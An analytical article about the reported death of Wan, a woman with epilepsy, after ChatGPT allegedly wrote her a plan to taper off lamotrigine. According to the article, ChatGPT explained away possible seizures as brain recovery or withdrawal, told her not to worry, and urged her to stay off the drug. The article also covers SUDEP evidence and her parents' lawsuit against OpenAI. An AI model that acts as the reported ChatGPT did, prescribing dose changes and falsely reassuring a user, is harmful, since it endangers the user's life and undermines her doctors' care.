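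A doctor could also have prescribed a nasal spray of diazepam or midazolam to keep at home for emergencies. These sprays are simple to use and can stop a cluster of seizures, but someone else usually has to give them because the patient is unconscious or confused. Wan spent most of her time at home, and her body was found three days after her last message, so a spray would have been of limited use unless the doctor had also asked who could stay with her or check on her each morning. Her parents were an obvious choice for the daily check because they often spoke to her by phone. According to 凤凰网, those calls had become less frequent as she talked more with ChatGPT, and her parents went through the conversations on her phone only after her death.

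## January to 11 February 2026: reassurance as symptoms appeared

While her doctors were unaware of the taper, Wan told ChatGPT about her symptoms, several of which resembled seizures. In the exchanges that the Times and her parents have made public, ChatGPT mostly explained the symptoms as signs that her brain was recovering.

### Trouble reading and a gap in her memory

Some time after the cuts began on 16 January, Wan told ChatGPT that she was having trouble understanding what she read. 凤凰网, summarising the Times's reading of the chat logs, reports that ChatGPT said this was because her brain was switching from being controlled by the drug to regulating itself.

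On another occasion she was sitting on the sofa with her computer and then found herself lying in bed, with no idea what had happened in between. Some of her earlier seizures had been like that. ChatGPT described the lapse as a "low-power mode" that comes before sleep. She also reported an odd feeling that may have come from a seizure, and ChatGPT told her that coming off the drug had started her thinking about time, death and identity. 凤凰网 gives no dates for these exchanges, so they are hard to match to the doses she was taking.

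The idea of a brain readjusting has some basis, since people who stop certain drugs, including many antidepressants, can feel dizzy or foggy for a few weeks while the body adapts. But Wan had epilepsy long before she took lamotrigine, and without it her brain would go back to having more seizures. Worsening symptoms also couldn't disprove the explanation. If trouble reading was a sign of progress, worse trouble could be a sign of more progress, and she would never have a reason to stop the taper.

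The episode on the sofa was probably a focal seizure, since people can walk around during one and remember nothing. ChatGPT's explanation was possible, because an exhausted person can also stumble to bed and forget doing so, but it was the wrong one to act on while Wan was cutting the drug that had reduced her seizures.

Feelings of dread, unreality or intense familiarity can also be seizures, particularly when they come on suddenly and pass within a minute or two. 凤凰网 does not describe Wan's feeling in enough detail to tell whether it was a seizure. ChatGPT could have asked how suddenly it started and whether she had ever felt it before a seizure.

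### The phone call with her father

In early February, Wan argued on the phone with her father, Qun, after telling him that she was taking less of her epilepsy drug. The fullest account is in ИноСМИ's *Девушка доверилась советам ChatGPT о приеме лекарств. Это стоило ей жизни* (2026), a Russian translation of Rosenbluth's article. Qun begged her to listen to her doctors, and she retorted that they did not care how the side effects affected her life. She then went silent for at least two minutes. He kept calling to her and thought that this seizure was lasting longer than her earlier ones. When she came round, they agreed to talk again after she had slept.

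The next day Wan told ChatGPT that she had heard her father's voice but could hardly make out the words, and then could not answer him. She suggested that perhaps it was not that serious. In ИноСМИ's version, ChatGPT replied that she did not need to worry so much about her health.

This is the best-documented of her symptoms because there are two accounts of it. Qun is suing OpenAI and recalled the call months later, but his daughter described it in writing within a day, before there was any lawsuit. Her description also makes it unlikely that she had gone quiet in anger. A seizure in the parts of the brain that handle language can leave a person awake and able to hear a voice, but unable to understand it or reply.

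English translations of ChatGPT's reassurance vary in strength. A firmer version is "You have absolutely no need to worry", and Bored Panda's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* has "No Need To Worry" in its headline. These probably translate the same reply, and the original Chinese would show which is closest. Even the mildest version was a bad answer to someone who had probably just had an unusually long seizure.

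According to ИноСМИ, Qun said his daughter told him she was splitting her tablets to cut her usual dose by a quarter, which would have left her on 300 milligrams a day. That does not fit the plan. If she was lowering the dose in even steps, she would have dropped below 300 milligrams in the first week and been taking roughly 80 to 145 milligrams in the first five days of February. She may have understated the cut to calm her father, or he or a translator may have turned "to a quarter" into "by a quarter". A quarter of 400 milligrams is 100, which she would have reached on about 3 or 4 February.

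Qun also knew that she had sometimes changed how she took her medicines when side effects bothered her or the drugs did not seem to help. OpenAI could use this to argue that she would have cut her dose without ChatGPT. But as far as Qun knew, the drug she was taking in February was helping. He gave her better advice than ChatGPT did, although he was in no position to judge her dose.

### The last two days

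Wan had stopped lamotrigine completely by 10 February, according to *A Woman Asked ChatGPT How to Get Off Her Seizure Meds*, a Gizmodo article that draws on the complaint (Cara, 2026). She told ChatGPT that she was tired, had trouble speaking and might be having seizures. ChatGPT allegedly answered that this was only withdrawal, and that in most cases the brain would "recover to be clearer, lighter, [and] more emotionally stable" than before the medication.

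Calling the symptoms withdrawal should have made the reply more urgent, because seizures are the main danger of stopping a seizure drug, not a harmless phase. The promise of a clearer and steadier mind also had little support. Some people think more clearly on a lower dose of a seizure drug, but frequent seizures tend to worsen memory and concentration.

When Wan asked in these last days about restarting lamotrigine, ChatGPT told her to stay at zero. Dupré quotes what appears to be part of the same advice: "your speech is slow, your sleep is poor, you must persevere". 凤凰网 also links this encouragement to her question about restarting. If the quote is part of that advice, ChatGPT probably wrote it between 9 and 11 February.

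The quoted sentence is an instruction to continue despite slow speech and bad sleep, and it does not mention seizures. Cara reports a broader allegation that ChatGPT repeatedly encouraged her to go on "despite her concerns", but that is not an instruction to continue through seizures either. The parents can still argue that the advice amounted to such an instruction, because she was reporting possible seizures at about the same time. Their argument would be much stronger if she had mentioned them in the same conversation.

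ChatGPT also allegedly told Wan that she no longer needed medication to keep her standing. Cara and 凤凰网 omit this claim, and without the exact wording or a date it is best treated as a second-hand paraphrase. The date matters because the statement would have been a rash prediction in mid-January but would have contradicted the symptoms she was describing on 10 or 11 February.

凤凰网 reports that Wan sent her last message after 11 p.m. on 11 February. In their last exchange, ChatGPT allegedly told her that the pain in her head was "not dangerous". 凤凰网 does not give the contents of the message, so this wording also needs checking against the logs.

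Most headaches are harmless, and poor sleep could have caused this one. But headaches are also common after seizures, and a person who has a seizure while alone can fall, hit her head and not remember it. ChatGPT could not rule out a seizure or a head injury.

### What the count of 158 measures

The Times found that Wan expressed concern about reducing her epilepsy drug at least 158 times. According to 凤凰网, Times reporters had the complete chat record from February 2023 until her death, so the count did not depend on extracts chosen by her parents' lawyers.

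If she raised all 158 concerns between 16 January and 11 February, she averaged almost six a day. At her 2025 average of 1,500 messages a week, that would be about one message in 37. Both figures are rough because 凤凰网 does not report which dates the count covers or whether several worried messages in one conversation counted separately.

The figure of 158 is a count of worries, not symptoms, so a question about whether her English would improve in time for an interview might count as much as a report of a blackout. It also doesn't mean that ChatGPT reassured her 158 times. ChatGPT sometimes advised her to see or trust a doctor, but 凤凰网 reports that in many conversations about dangerous symptoms it didn't do so and repeatedly told her not to worry. Cara's summary of the complaint also acknowledges that ChatGPT at times advised her to talk to her doctor.

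A more useful count would start with the messages in which she described a possible seizure and record whether ChatGPT told her to get medical help that day. There may be only ten or twenty such messages. A caution given on an uneventful day in January would have done little to help her the day after the phone call.

The figure of 158 is better evidence about Wan's state of mind. She kept raising doubts about the plan, which suggests that she had not settled on it and remained open to persuasion. That counts against the idea that she would have stopped the drug anyway.

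### Whether ChatGPT changed the plan when she had seizures

The published exchanges do not yet support the statement by the parents' lawyer, Benjamin Schenk, that ChatGPT adjusted the taper when Wan had seizures. 凤凰网, IT之家 and WPXI all describe changes to the schedule, but none links a particular change to a particular seizure.

ChatGPT reportedly offered explanations for Wan's symptoms. 凤凰网 and ИноСМИ mention no change of dose after the episode on the sofa or the phone call. When Wan asked about restarting, ChatGPT advised against it.

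Schenk may have seen messages that journalists have not quoted. If he is right, the case against OpenAI becomes more serious, because ChatGPT would have identified some of the episodes as seizures and continued the taper anyway, rather than mistaking them for sleepiness. But Schenk may be using "seizures" for episodes that ChatGPT never described that way, and the adjustments may have been responses to tiredness or slow speech. Comparing each revised schedule with Wan's messages from the day before would probably settle the question.

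### How a doctor would read these symptoms

A doctor would have treated Wan's lost time and her inability to speak on the phone as possible seizures from the start. Her tiredness and slow reading were vaguer symptoms that could have come from bad sleep, worry about her job, or seizures she did not remember, so a doctor would have asked about gaps in her day, a bitten tongue, unexplained bruises and a wet bed.

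Wan was having a few seizures a month before the taper, so one or two in late January would not prove that the lower dose had caused them. They would still be a reason to stop reducing the dose, because waiting for proof would mean waiting for more seizures. Patients with epilepsy are usually told to contact their clinic promptly if their seizures become longer, more frequent or different from usual. According to her father, the seizure during the phone call was longer than usual.

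Some situations call for an ambulance. The CDC's first-aid advice is to call 911 if:

- a seizure lasts more than five minutes
- a second seizure comes soon after the first
- the person has trouble breathing or waking up afterwards
- the person is hurt, or the seizure happens in water

The CDC also advises calling 911 if the seizure is the person's first, or if the person is pregnant or has a condition such as diabetes or heart disease. Confusion that does not clear is also an emergency, because a seizure can continue without jerking. A headache is an emergency if it is sudden and severe, follows a blow to the head, or comes with confusion, weakness on one side, or fever and a stiff neck.

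The two-minute silence on the phone would not by itself have met the five-minute rule. But these rules depend on someone else watching. A person alone cannot time her own seizure, and may be unable to call for help during it or remember it later, so someone in Wan's position needed to seek help sooner than the rules suggest.

On the day after the call, ChatGPT could have replied safely, without making a diagnosis, by telling Wan that she had probably had a seizure and that the lower dose might be the reason. It should have advised her not to cut the dose further and to phone Poolos's clinic straight away, list every dose she had taken since 16 January, and ask what to take that night. It should also have advised her not to drive, take a bath or spend the night alone if she could avoid it.

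By 11 February ChatGPT needed to respond more urgently, because she was taking no lamotrigine and had reported possible seizures. Her clinic would have been closed after 11 p.m., but large epilepsy centres generally have a neurologist on call at night. ChatGPT should have told her to ring the on-call neurologist at once and, if she could not get through, to go to an emergency department without driving herself. It could also have suggested that she phone her parents and stay on the line while she arranged help. If they were at home in China, it was mid-afternoon there.

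## February 2026: the death, the drug level and whether the taper caused it

Wan died in her Seattle apartment on or about 12 February 2026, and her body was found there on 14 February. EconoTimes reports that the complaint gives these dates, the King County medical examiner's finding of SUDEP, and the result of a blood test after her death, which measured 0.64 micrograms of lamotrigine per millilitre against a laboratory range of 3 to 14.

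### The date and the diagnosis

The date of death is the medical examiner's estimate, according to 凤凰网. A pathologist can date a death only roughly when the body is found days later, but the messages from Wan's phone narrow the range. She sent the last one after 11 p.m. on 11 February. In 2025 she averaged more than 200 messages a day, so even one day of silence would have been unusual. She probably died, or became unable to type, that night or the next morning.

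*The analysis of SUDEP forensic autopsies leading to preventable events*, a forensic review, recommends that pathologists examine the scene, the circumstances and the person's medical history as well as the body before attributing a death to SUDEP. A bitten tongue or fresh bruises can point to a seizure, but their absence doesn't rule one out. Another review, *The application of SUDEP in forensic diagnosis*, reports signs of a recent seizure in 58% of autopsied cases.

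EconoTimes, Colliander and WPXI don't report whether Wan had such injuries, what position she was found in or the state of her heart. Her position would be relevant because most people who die of SUDEP are found face down. Autopsies in SUDEP cases often find slight scarring or mild narrowing of the coronary arteries, but *Sudden unexpected death in epilepsy*, a review of autopsy studies, concludes that such findings are not enough to explain a sudden death. If OpenAI's experts found something similar in Wan's autopsy report, it would not by itself establish another cause of death.

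The standard definition of SUDEP excludes deaths in a documented seizure lasting 30 minutes or more. Nobody was there to time a seizure, so the medical examiner could not have ruled out a long one. That uncertainty does little to help OpenAI's case, because stopping a seizure drug is a well-known trigger of very long seizures.

### What the blood level shows

Colliander puts the level at about a fifth of the lowest therapeutic level (0.64 ÷ 3 ≈ 21%). It is less than 5% of the top of the therapeutic range. Colliander and EconoTimes are almost certainly describing the same test.

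The result mostly reflects the lamotrigine level when she died, rather than on the day someone found her. The liver clears most of the drug and stops working at death, so the level did not keep falling at its usual rate until 14 February.

Drug levels can change after death. Some drugs break down, and others seep out of the liver, heart and lungs into nearby blood, which is why pathologists prefer a sample from a leg vein to one from the heart. Researchers have studied these changes less thoroughly for lamotrigine than for older seizure drugs. Forensic laboratories also often test whole blood, while the usual ranges are for serum or plasma, the liquid part of blood.

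These problems make the second decimal place meaningless, but they probably didn't make a normal level look this low. Wan's true level would need to have been almost five times the measured one to reach the bottom of the normal range.

The test therefore supports the account in the chat logs that she had cut her dose drastically, and it doesn't depend on what she typed. But it can't show that she had a seizure on the night she died, or how much lamotrigine she needed to prevent one.

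### Why the level cannot reveal her dose

A drug's half-life is the time the body takes to clear half of it. The US label for lamotrigine gives an average half-life of about 25 hours, with a range of about 12 to 62 hours, in healthy adults who take it regularly with no other medicines.

Suppose Wan's level on 400 milligrams a day was 8 micrograms per millilitre and she then took nothing more. With a 25-hour half-life, it would have dropped to 4 after 25 hours, 2 after 50 and 1 after 75. It would have reached 0.64 after about 91 hours, a little under four days.

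Many other dosing histories lead to the same result. The table uses the same assumptions, but for a hypothetical case in which she had settled on a lower dose before stopping.

| Daily dose before stopping | Level on that dose (micrograms per millilitre) | Time without the drug to reach 0.64 |
|---|---|---|
| 400 mg | 8 | 91 hours |
| 200 mg | 4 | 66 hours |
| 150 mg | 3 | 56 hours |
| 100 mg | 2 | 41 hours |
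| 50 mg | 1 | 16 hours |
| 32 mg | 0.64 | None: she would still be taking it |

The starting level of 8 is an assumption. Her real level on the full dose could have been 5 or 12, which would change every row. Contraceptive pills containing oestrogen can also roughly halve lamotrigine levels, and the seizure drug valproate can double lamotrigine's half-life. An earlier blood result from her clinic would narrow the possibilities considerably. The test she declined on 29 January would have narrowed them further, because it would have shown her level partway through the taper.

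The measured level is, if anything, a little higher than the plan in the complaint would have produced. If Wan had cut her dose from 400 milligrams to zero in equal daily steps, her level would have been about 0.5 when she reached zero on 9 or 10 February, and about 0.1 by 12 February. Perhaps she cleared the drug slowly, took an extra tablet near the end, or started with a level above 8. Movement of the drug after death could also have raised the reading.

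Alternatively, her last cut may have been large. Someone who stopped abruptly from 150 milligrams a day would reach a blood level of 0.64 in a little over two days, which fits the reported dates. IT之家 reported that ChatGPT at one point made 150 milligrams the lowest dose in the plan. If Wan stayed near that dose until about 9 February and then stopped, the taper ended far more abruptly than "25 days" suggests. The blood level alone can't establish this, but it is a good reason to read the early February messages closely.

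A tablet count might help more than further calculation. Wan would have used 10,000 milligrams of lamotrigine over 25 days at her full dose and about half that on an even taper, a difference of about twenty-five 200-milligram tablets. Pharmacy records would show when she last picked up a supply, and whoever cleared her apartment may have kept the bottle.

### How SUDEP happens and who is most at risk

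The best evidence on how SUDEP happens comes from deaths in epilepsy monitoring units, the hospital wards where doctors record patients' seizures. For the MORTEMUS study, published in 2013, Philippe Ryvlin and colleagues surveyed 147 units and collected 16 SUDEP deaths. Ten had usable recordings of both heartbeat and breathing. In all ten, the patient had a tonic-clonic seizure and breathed rapidly afterwards, and then breathing and heartbeat began to fail within three minutes. Breathing stopped permanently before the heart did.

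Most of those deaths happened at night, when staff were less likely to notice. Sixteen deaths in hospital can't represent every SUDEP death, and some people probably die without a tonic-clonic seizure. But the sequence explains why such seizures matter so much, and why someone nearby might prevent a death by turning the patient over and calling for help.

In a 2017 guideline, the American Academy of Neurology and the American Epilepsy Society estimated that SUDEP kills about 1.2 in every 1,000 adults with epilepsy each year. People with three or more tonic-clonic seizures a year had about 15 times the risk of people with none.

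In 2020 Olafur Sveinsson and colleagues published a larger Swedish study comparing 255 people who died of SUDEP with 1,148 living people with epilepsy. A tonic-clonic seizure in the previous year was associated with about 27 times the odds of SUDEP. People who had only other kinds of seizure had no clear increase. For people who had tonic-clonic seizures and did not share a bedroom, the odds were about 67 times those of people with neither risk factor. That estimate is imprecise, but the finding is directly relevant to Wan, who seems to have been alone at night.

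Given the Swedish results, the type of seizure Wan had matters more than the number. Several of the episodes she described to ChatGPT, such as the lost time on the sofa, sound like focal seizures without convulsions. If she had no tonic-clonic seizures while taking 400 milligrams, her risk of SUDEP may have been fairly low even though she had a few seizures a month. Cutting the drug could then have raised her risk a great deal, because a focal seizure can spread through the brain and become tonic-clonic, and seizure drugs help prevent that.

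If she was already having tonic-clonic seizures every month, her risk of death was high before the taper, and OpenAI could more easily argue that she might have died anyway. Milder epilepsy would help the parents' case on causation. Her clinic's records should show how severe her epilepsy was.

### Drug levels and missed doses in people who died

Autopsy studies offer weak evidence that low drug levels cause SUDEP. *Analysis of forensic autopsy cases associated with epilepsy* covers 31 deaths, some from SUDEP and some from other causes. Thirteen of the 31 people had detectable seizure drugs in their blood, 12 at therapeutic levels and one above. Drug use did not differ significantly between the SUDEP deaths and the others.

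OpenAI could cite that result, but 31 cases are too few to rule out even a large difference. The comparison could also hide the effect of missed medicine if some people in the other group died in accidents during seizures, because missed medicine may have contributed to those deaths too.

*Characteristics of deceased subjects transported to a postmortem imaging center* reports that 12.1% of people in a series of unusual deaths related to epilepsy had stopped their seizure drugs. The study had no living comparison group, so it can't show whether people who stop are more likely to die. The 12.1% is also uncertain, because police chose which bodies to send to the center and supplied the information about medicines.

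Studies that compare the dead with living patients are more informative. In a second paper from the Swedish study, Sveinsson and colleagues found that people whose medical records mentioned missed medication had about 2.75 times the odds of SUDEP (plausible range about 1.6 to 4.8). Edward Faught and colleagues had earlier examined insurance claims from more than 33,000 American Medicaid patients with epilepsy. They found that the rate of death from any cause, not only SUDEP, was more than three times as high in periods when patients had collected too little medicine to cover 80% of days.

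Neither study proves that the missed medicine was responsible. People who miss doses may also drink more, sleep badly or have depression, and statistical adjustment can't account for all such differences. But both results are consistent with the mechanism, and Wan stopped completely, whereas many patients in these studies had only missed some doses.

An opposite worry is that seizure drugs themselves might contribute to SUDEP. *The application of SUDEP in forensic diagnosis* cites studies in which people on three drugs had ten times the risk of people on one, most likely because doctors give more drugs to people with worse epilepsy. The Swedish study, which accounted for tonic-clonic seizures, found a lower risk among people taking three or more drugs and no increase with any particular drug.

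### What the trials show about stopping

The best-known withdrawal trial, published in 1991 by Britain's Medical Research Council study group, included 1,013 people who had been free of seizures for at least two years. The researchers randomly assigned them to continue treatment or stop it slowly. Two years later, 41% of those assigned to stop had had another seizure, compared with 22% of those assigned to continue.

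A smaller Norwegian trial, published by Morten Lossius and colleagues in 2008, followed about 160 patients who had also gone at least two years without a seizure. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was still taking the drug. Within a year, 15% of the patients taken off their drug relapsed, against 7% of those who stayed on it, a difference that could have been due to chance.

Wan would not have qualified for either trial. She was already having several seizures a month, so the question was how much worse they would get, not whether they would return. The trial percentages can't be applied to her and would almost certainly understate the risk of stopping. An ethics committee would probably not approve a trial that took people like her off an effective drug at home.

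Epilepsy monitoring units provide evidence closer to Wan's case. Doctors there often reduce patients' seizure drugs to make seizures more likely, so that they can record them. The patients have active epilepsy, as Wan did, but nurses watch them and can give emergency medicine. ChatGPT's plan involved a similar reduction without that supervision. MORTEMUS estimated a SUDEP rate of about 5 per 1,000 patient-years in these units and suggested that drug withdrawal might have contributed.

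Perhaps the most useful comparison comes from trials in which patients who still have seizures despite treatment receive either an extra drug or a placebo. In 2011 Ryvlin and colleagues combined 112 such trials. Patients on effective doses of the extra drug had 0.9 definite or probable SUDEP deaths per 1,000 patient-years, compared with 6.9 for those on placebo.

The difference is more than sevenfold, and personality or habits can't easily explain it because assignment was random. But it rests on about 20 deaths, so the true ratio could be much smaller or larger. Removing a drug also differs somewhat from adding one, because the body can react to withdrawal. If that matters here, it probably makes stopping more dangerous than never having started.

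### From a raised risk to a cause of death

Given this research, the taper very likely raised Wan's risk of SUDEP, but it is harder to show that it caused her death. WPXI and EconoTimes report that her parents allege the reduction "contributed" to her death. That claim is easier to defend than Law360's phrase about a drug that was keeping her alive, because most people who stop a seizure drug survive.

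If stopping a drug doubles the risk of death, half of the people who die after stopping would not have died when they did if they had kept taking it. If the risk is R times as high, that share is (R − 1) ÷ R. The Swedish figure of 2.75 for missed medication gives a share of 64%, with a plausible range of about 37% to 79%. The comparison of 6.9 with 0.9 from the add-on trials gives 87%.

These estimates are averages over groups, and they assume that each study measured a real effect of the medicine. They give a rough idea of how strong the case is before anyone considers Wan's own symptoms, but they aren't the probability that the taper killed her. Most are above one half, which matters because civil cases generally require proof that a claim is more likely true than not.

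Wan's own history strengthens the link. She had lived with epilepsy for about 17 years. During the taper she reported possible seizures, including the one on the phone with her father. She then died within about three days of the date the plan reached zero, with little lamotrigine in her blood.

The timing of Wan's death is, on its own, weak evidence that the taper caused it. About 50 million people worldwide have epilepsy, and SUDEP kills tens of thousands of them each year. So many people use chatbots that some will, by coincidence, die shortly after asking one about their medicine. Their families and lawyers will look at those conversations, while nobody sues over a conversation that ended well. The timing counts for more in Wan's case because stopping lamotrigine could have killed her through a known mechanism, and her symptoms and blood level fit it.

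On the public evidence, the taper probably contributed to Wan's death. OpenAI's best medical counterargument is that she had active epilepsy and that SUDEP also kills people who take every dose. Both points are true, and they show that she could have died without the taper, but they don't make that equally likely. The conclusion would be weaker if her records showed frequent tonic-clonic seizures before January, and considerably stronger if they showed none for a year or more on 400 milligrams.

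### Whether she would have stopped without ChatGPT

Even if the taper caused her death, the parents still have to connect it to ChatGPT. Wan raised the idea of taking less lamotrigine herself, and her father said she had changed how she took her medicines before. Many people with epilepsy change how they take their medicines without help from a chatbot. In the Medicaid study, patients had too little medicine to cover their prescriptions in about a quarter of the periods examined.

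But lowering the dose is different from stopping the drug. If Wan's level on 400 milligrams was 8, a cut to 300 would have left it at about 6, well inside the laboratory range. She might have had a few more seizures, or none. So OpenAI would need to show that she would probably have stopped completely and stayed off the drug anyway, not just that she would have changed her dose.

Her searches and messages outside ChatGPT could help show what she would have done without it. If she had already found a withdrawal schedule on a forum, or told a friend in December that she meant to stop, ChatGPT's plan would look less important. If nothing outside the chat logs mentions stopping, her parents' account would be more convincing. Journalists have so far concentrated on the logs, which are the least likely place to find this out.

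It also depends on what ChatGPT would have done instead. If it had refused in January to write a schedule, Wan might have given up, but she might also have asked another chatbot or made her own plan. If it had explained why stopping was dangerous and helped her ask Poolos about her speech, she would have had a realistic alternative.

The connection is clearest in the last days, when Wan asked about restarting. By then it hardly matters who first thought of the taper. One 200-milligram tablet of lamotrigine raises the blood level in an average-sized adult by roughly 3 micrograms per millilitre within a few hours. A day of her old dose could have brought her back into the laboratory range, and a doctor could probably still have restarted the drug that quickly on 10 or 11 February.

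She might have died on the night of 11 February even with a higher lamotrigine level, and she might have ignored advice to call a doctor. But she was asking whether to go back on the drug, so it is much less speculative to suppose that she would have followed a "yes" than to guess what she would have done in January without ChatGPT.

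## October to December 2026: the lawsuit and OpenAI's answer

To win, Wan's parents need to show both that the taper contributed to her death and that a legal rule makes OpenAI responsible for what ChatGPT wrote. They rely on several such rules, the most unusual of which is the ban on practising medicine without a licence.

### The defendants, the claims and the remedies

Qun Wan and Meiqin Xu filed their complaint in San Francisco County Superior Court on 27 October 2026. Colliander reports that they are suing OpenAI, three related companies and Sam Altman personally. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), which a legal advocacy group helped to bring for another ChatGPT user, describes a non-profit foundation that governs the group, a for-profit company that develops and sells ChatGPT, and a third company that owns the intellectual property. Suing all the companies makes it harder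 for any one of them to blame a company outside the case.

To hold Altman liable, the parents would have to show that he personally took part in decisions that caused the harm, because being chief executive isn't enough by itself. The other user, Scott Winters, alleges that Altman sped up GPT-4o's release in 2024 and knowingly bypassed safety procedures. EconoTimes reports only a general allegation from Wan's parents that OpenAI put engagement and user growth ahead of safeguards.

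The complaint contains eight claims, but neither EconoTimes nor Colliander lists them all. Together they name wrongful death, product liability, failure to warn, and negligence through the unlicensed practice of medicine and psychology. The remaining claims may resemble those in suits brought by other lawyers. For example, Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) pleads design defect and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. It also pleads negligence under California's business code, unfair competition, and negligent undertaking (taking on a protective task and doing it carelessly).

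According to EconoTimes, the parents want compensatory damages, punitive damages and a court order changing ChatGPT's safeguards for medical advice. California allows punitive damages only on clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Parents can't normally recover them for wrongful death, so Wan's parents would have to claim them on behalf of her estate. Washington State, where she lived and died, generally bars punitive damages, which gives OpenAI a reason to argue that Washington law should apply.

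The court order could also be hard to get. OpenAI has removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT and can argue that there is nothing left to fix. The parents would then need evidence that OpenAI's current models still give similar advice.

### One judge for the ChatGPT cases

Colliander reports that the Wan case has joined a group of ChatGPT suits before a single judge in San Francisco. Judge Stephen Murphy approved the grouping on 3 February 2026, about nine days before Wan died. His order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court of California, 2026) covers twelve suits from several counties. OpenAI supported the grouping, but two plaintiffs opposed it, including Matthew Raine, whose 16-year-old son Adam had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT.

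Coordination lets one judge settle shared disputes over evidence and law, but each family keeps its own case and must prove its own facts. Wan's parents could use the same internal OpenAI documents about GPT-4o as the other families. They would need their own medical experts, because most of the original suits make different allegations. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes claims that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and encouraged suicide.

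A new case doesn't join the group automatically. Murphy declined to include one suit in February because he had no evidence that its lawyers had given proper notice. Colliander was writing the day after Wan's parents filed, so he may have meant that their lawyers had asked for the case to join, not that a judge had agreed.

No hearing, ruling or formal answer from OpenAI in the Wan case seems to have become public by early December 2026. This is unsurprising, because a defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after receiving the complaint, and judges in coordinated cases often extend that deadline. OpenAI may begin with a demurrer, which asks the court to dismiss a claim by arguing that it would fail even if every alleged fact were true. A demurrer would probably produce the first ruling on whether a company can practise medicine through a chatbot.

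KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes families who are still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. OpenAI lost a motion in a related federal case in April 2026. According to Hagens Berman, a law firm on the plaintiffs' side, Chief US District Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the suit in deference to an overlapping case. That ruling was about which court should hear the dispute, so it is weak evidence of who would win.

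### Defective design

Strict product liability lets an injured person win without proving that the manufacturer was careless. Wan's parents would have to show that ChatGPT is a product, that its design was defective, and that the defect contributed to her death.

Courts have long hesitated to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia and eating poisonous mushrooms. A federal appeals court applying California law held that strict liability did not cover the ideas in the book, but suggested that software might be a product if it failed to do what its makers designed it to do. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a design-defect claim proceed against Character.AI, another chatbot company, but only to the extent that it concerned the app's design rather than the ideas in its replies.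 Neither decision binds the California judge.

The parents therefore have good reason to challenge the system as well as its replies. They could argue that OpenAI built a chatbot that complied when a user kept asking, and that had no reliable way to stop when a person with epilepsy asked how to come off her seizure drug.

California recognises two tests for a defective design. Under the first, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Under the second, if the parents show that the design contributed to the death, OpenAI has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. This shift in the burden of proof could help the parents a lot, because OpenAI holds most of the evidence about how GPT-4o worked.

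A safer version of GPT-4o could still have explained the risks of stopping lamotrigine while declining to write a dosing schedule without a clinician's involvement. OpenAI could object that nurses and pharmacists have sound reasons to ask for such schedules. Refusing them would be a real drawback, but a small one compared with the danger of giving a schedule to a patient who is hiding it from her doctors.

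### Failure to warn

For this claim, the parents must show that OpenAI knew or could have known of a risk, that an ordinary user would not have recognised it, that OpenAI gave no adequate warning, and that a better warning would probably have made a difference.

ChatGPT displays a general notice that it can make mistakes and users should check important information. Under OpenAI's terms of use, users also should not treat its answers as a substitute for professional advice. Neither notice suggests that ChatGPT might explain away a seizure. A general notice also does little good directly below a reply telling the reader not to worry.

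The last requirement is harder to prove. Early in the January planning, GPT-4o reportedly told Wan to consult a doctor, and she carried on. OpenAI will probably argue that another warning would have changed nothing. The parents can answer that this general advice did not mention the danger of stopping lamotrigine, and that Wan's repeated doubts about the taper suggest she might have heeded a specific warning.

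### Practising medicine without a licence

The parents' lawyer, Benjamin Schenk, argues that ChatGPT practised medicine by diagnosing Wan, writing her dosing schedule and adjusting it. Colliander doesn't give the section numbers for this claim, but the obvious ones are sections 2052 and 2903 of California's Business and Professions Code.

Section 2052 forbids anyone without a medical licence to diagnose, treat or prescribe for a physical or mental condition. California's broad definition of diagnosis includes unpaid diagnoses and some that people make with machines. Telling a woman with epilepsy that her blank spell was a "low-power mode" could count as diagnosis, and so could telling her that possible seizures were only withdrawal. The schedule looks more like treatment. Dupré reports that ChatGPT had also suggested changing a dose before, when it offered Wan the option to "start microdosing"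 her antidepressant in 2025.

Section 2903 forbids the unlicensed practice of psychology, which includes using psychological methods to influence a person's behaviour. The parents could point to the messages that praised Wan for managing her own medicine and urged her to persevere. This claim seems weaker because friends and sports coaches also encourage people, and California's definition of psychotherapy requires a professional relationship.

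Breaking a licensing law does not automatically make OpenAI liable. Section 669 of California's Evidence Code lets a court presume negligence if:

- the defendant broke a law
- the violation caused the injury or death
- the law exists to prevent that kind of harm
- the victim was one of the people it exists to protect

OpenAI could then rebut the presumption by showing that it had acted as a reasonable company would if it wanted to obey the law.

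Licensing laws exist to protect patients from incompetent treatment, so the last two conditions should be fairly easy to meet. Causation is harder to prove, because Wan was hurt by the bad advice rather than by the missing licence. New York's highest court used similar reasoning in *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), when it held that a chiropractor's lack of a licence did not prove he had been negligent in treating a patient who became paralysed. New York's legislature later changed the rule for medicine, and the decision never bound California. Wan's parents would still be wise to prove that the advice was bad by a doctor's standards. Her specialist's view that stopping lamotrigine would have been malpractice is a good start.

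### Whether software can practise

Colliander reports that OpenAI has already argued in another lawsuit that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and cannot practise law. The medical version of that argument would be that only people practise medicine. ChatGPT has no licence, has no patients in the usual sense and cannot issue a prescription that a pharmacy would accept.

California's medical licensing law could still apply even though ChatGPT isn't a person, because the parents are suing OpenAI and the law counts companies as persons. Only human beings can get a licence, but a company that hired unlicensed staff to diagnose people by phone could not escape the law by arguing that companies can't be licensed. Replacing the staff with software doesn't obviously change that.

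OpenAI has a better argument in the distinction between publishing information and advising an individual. Anyone may write a book about epilepsy drugs, and the First Amendment protects much speech about health. OpenAI can say that ChatGPT is closer to a book that answers questions. Wan's parents can reply that a book cannot ask a reader how last night went and then set the next day's dose. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the US Supreme Court drew a similar line for financial newsletters, whose publishers did not have to register as investment advisers if their advice was not tailored to individual clients. On that reasoning, a personal schedule for stopping lamotrigine looks like practicing medicine, while a general explanation of the drug does not.

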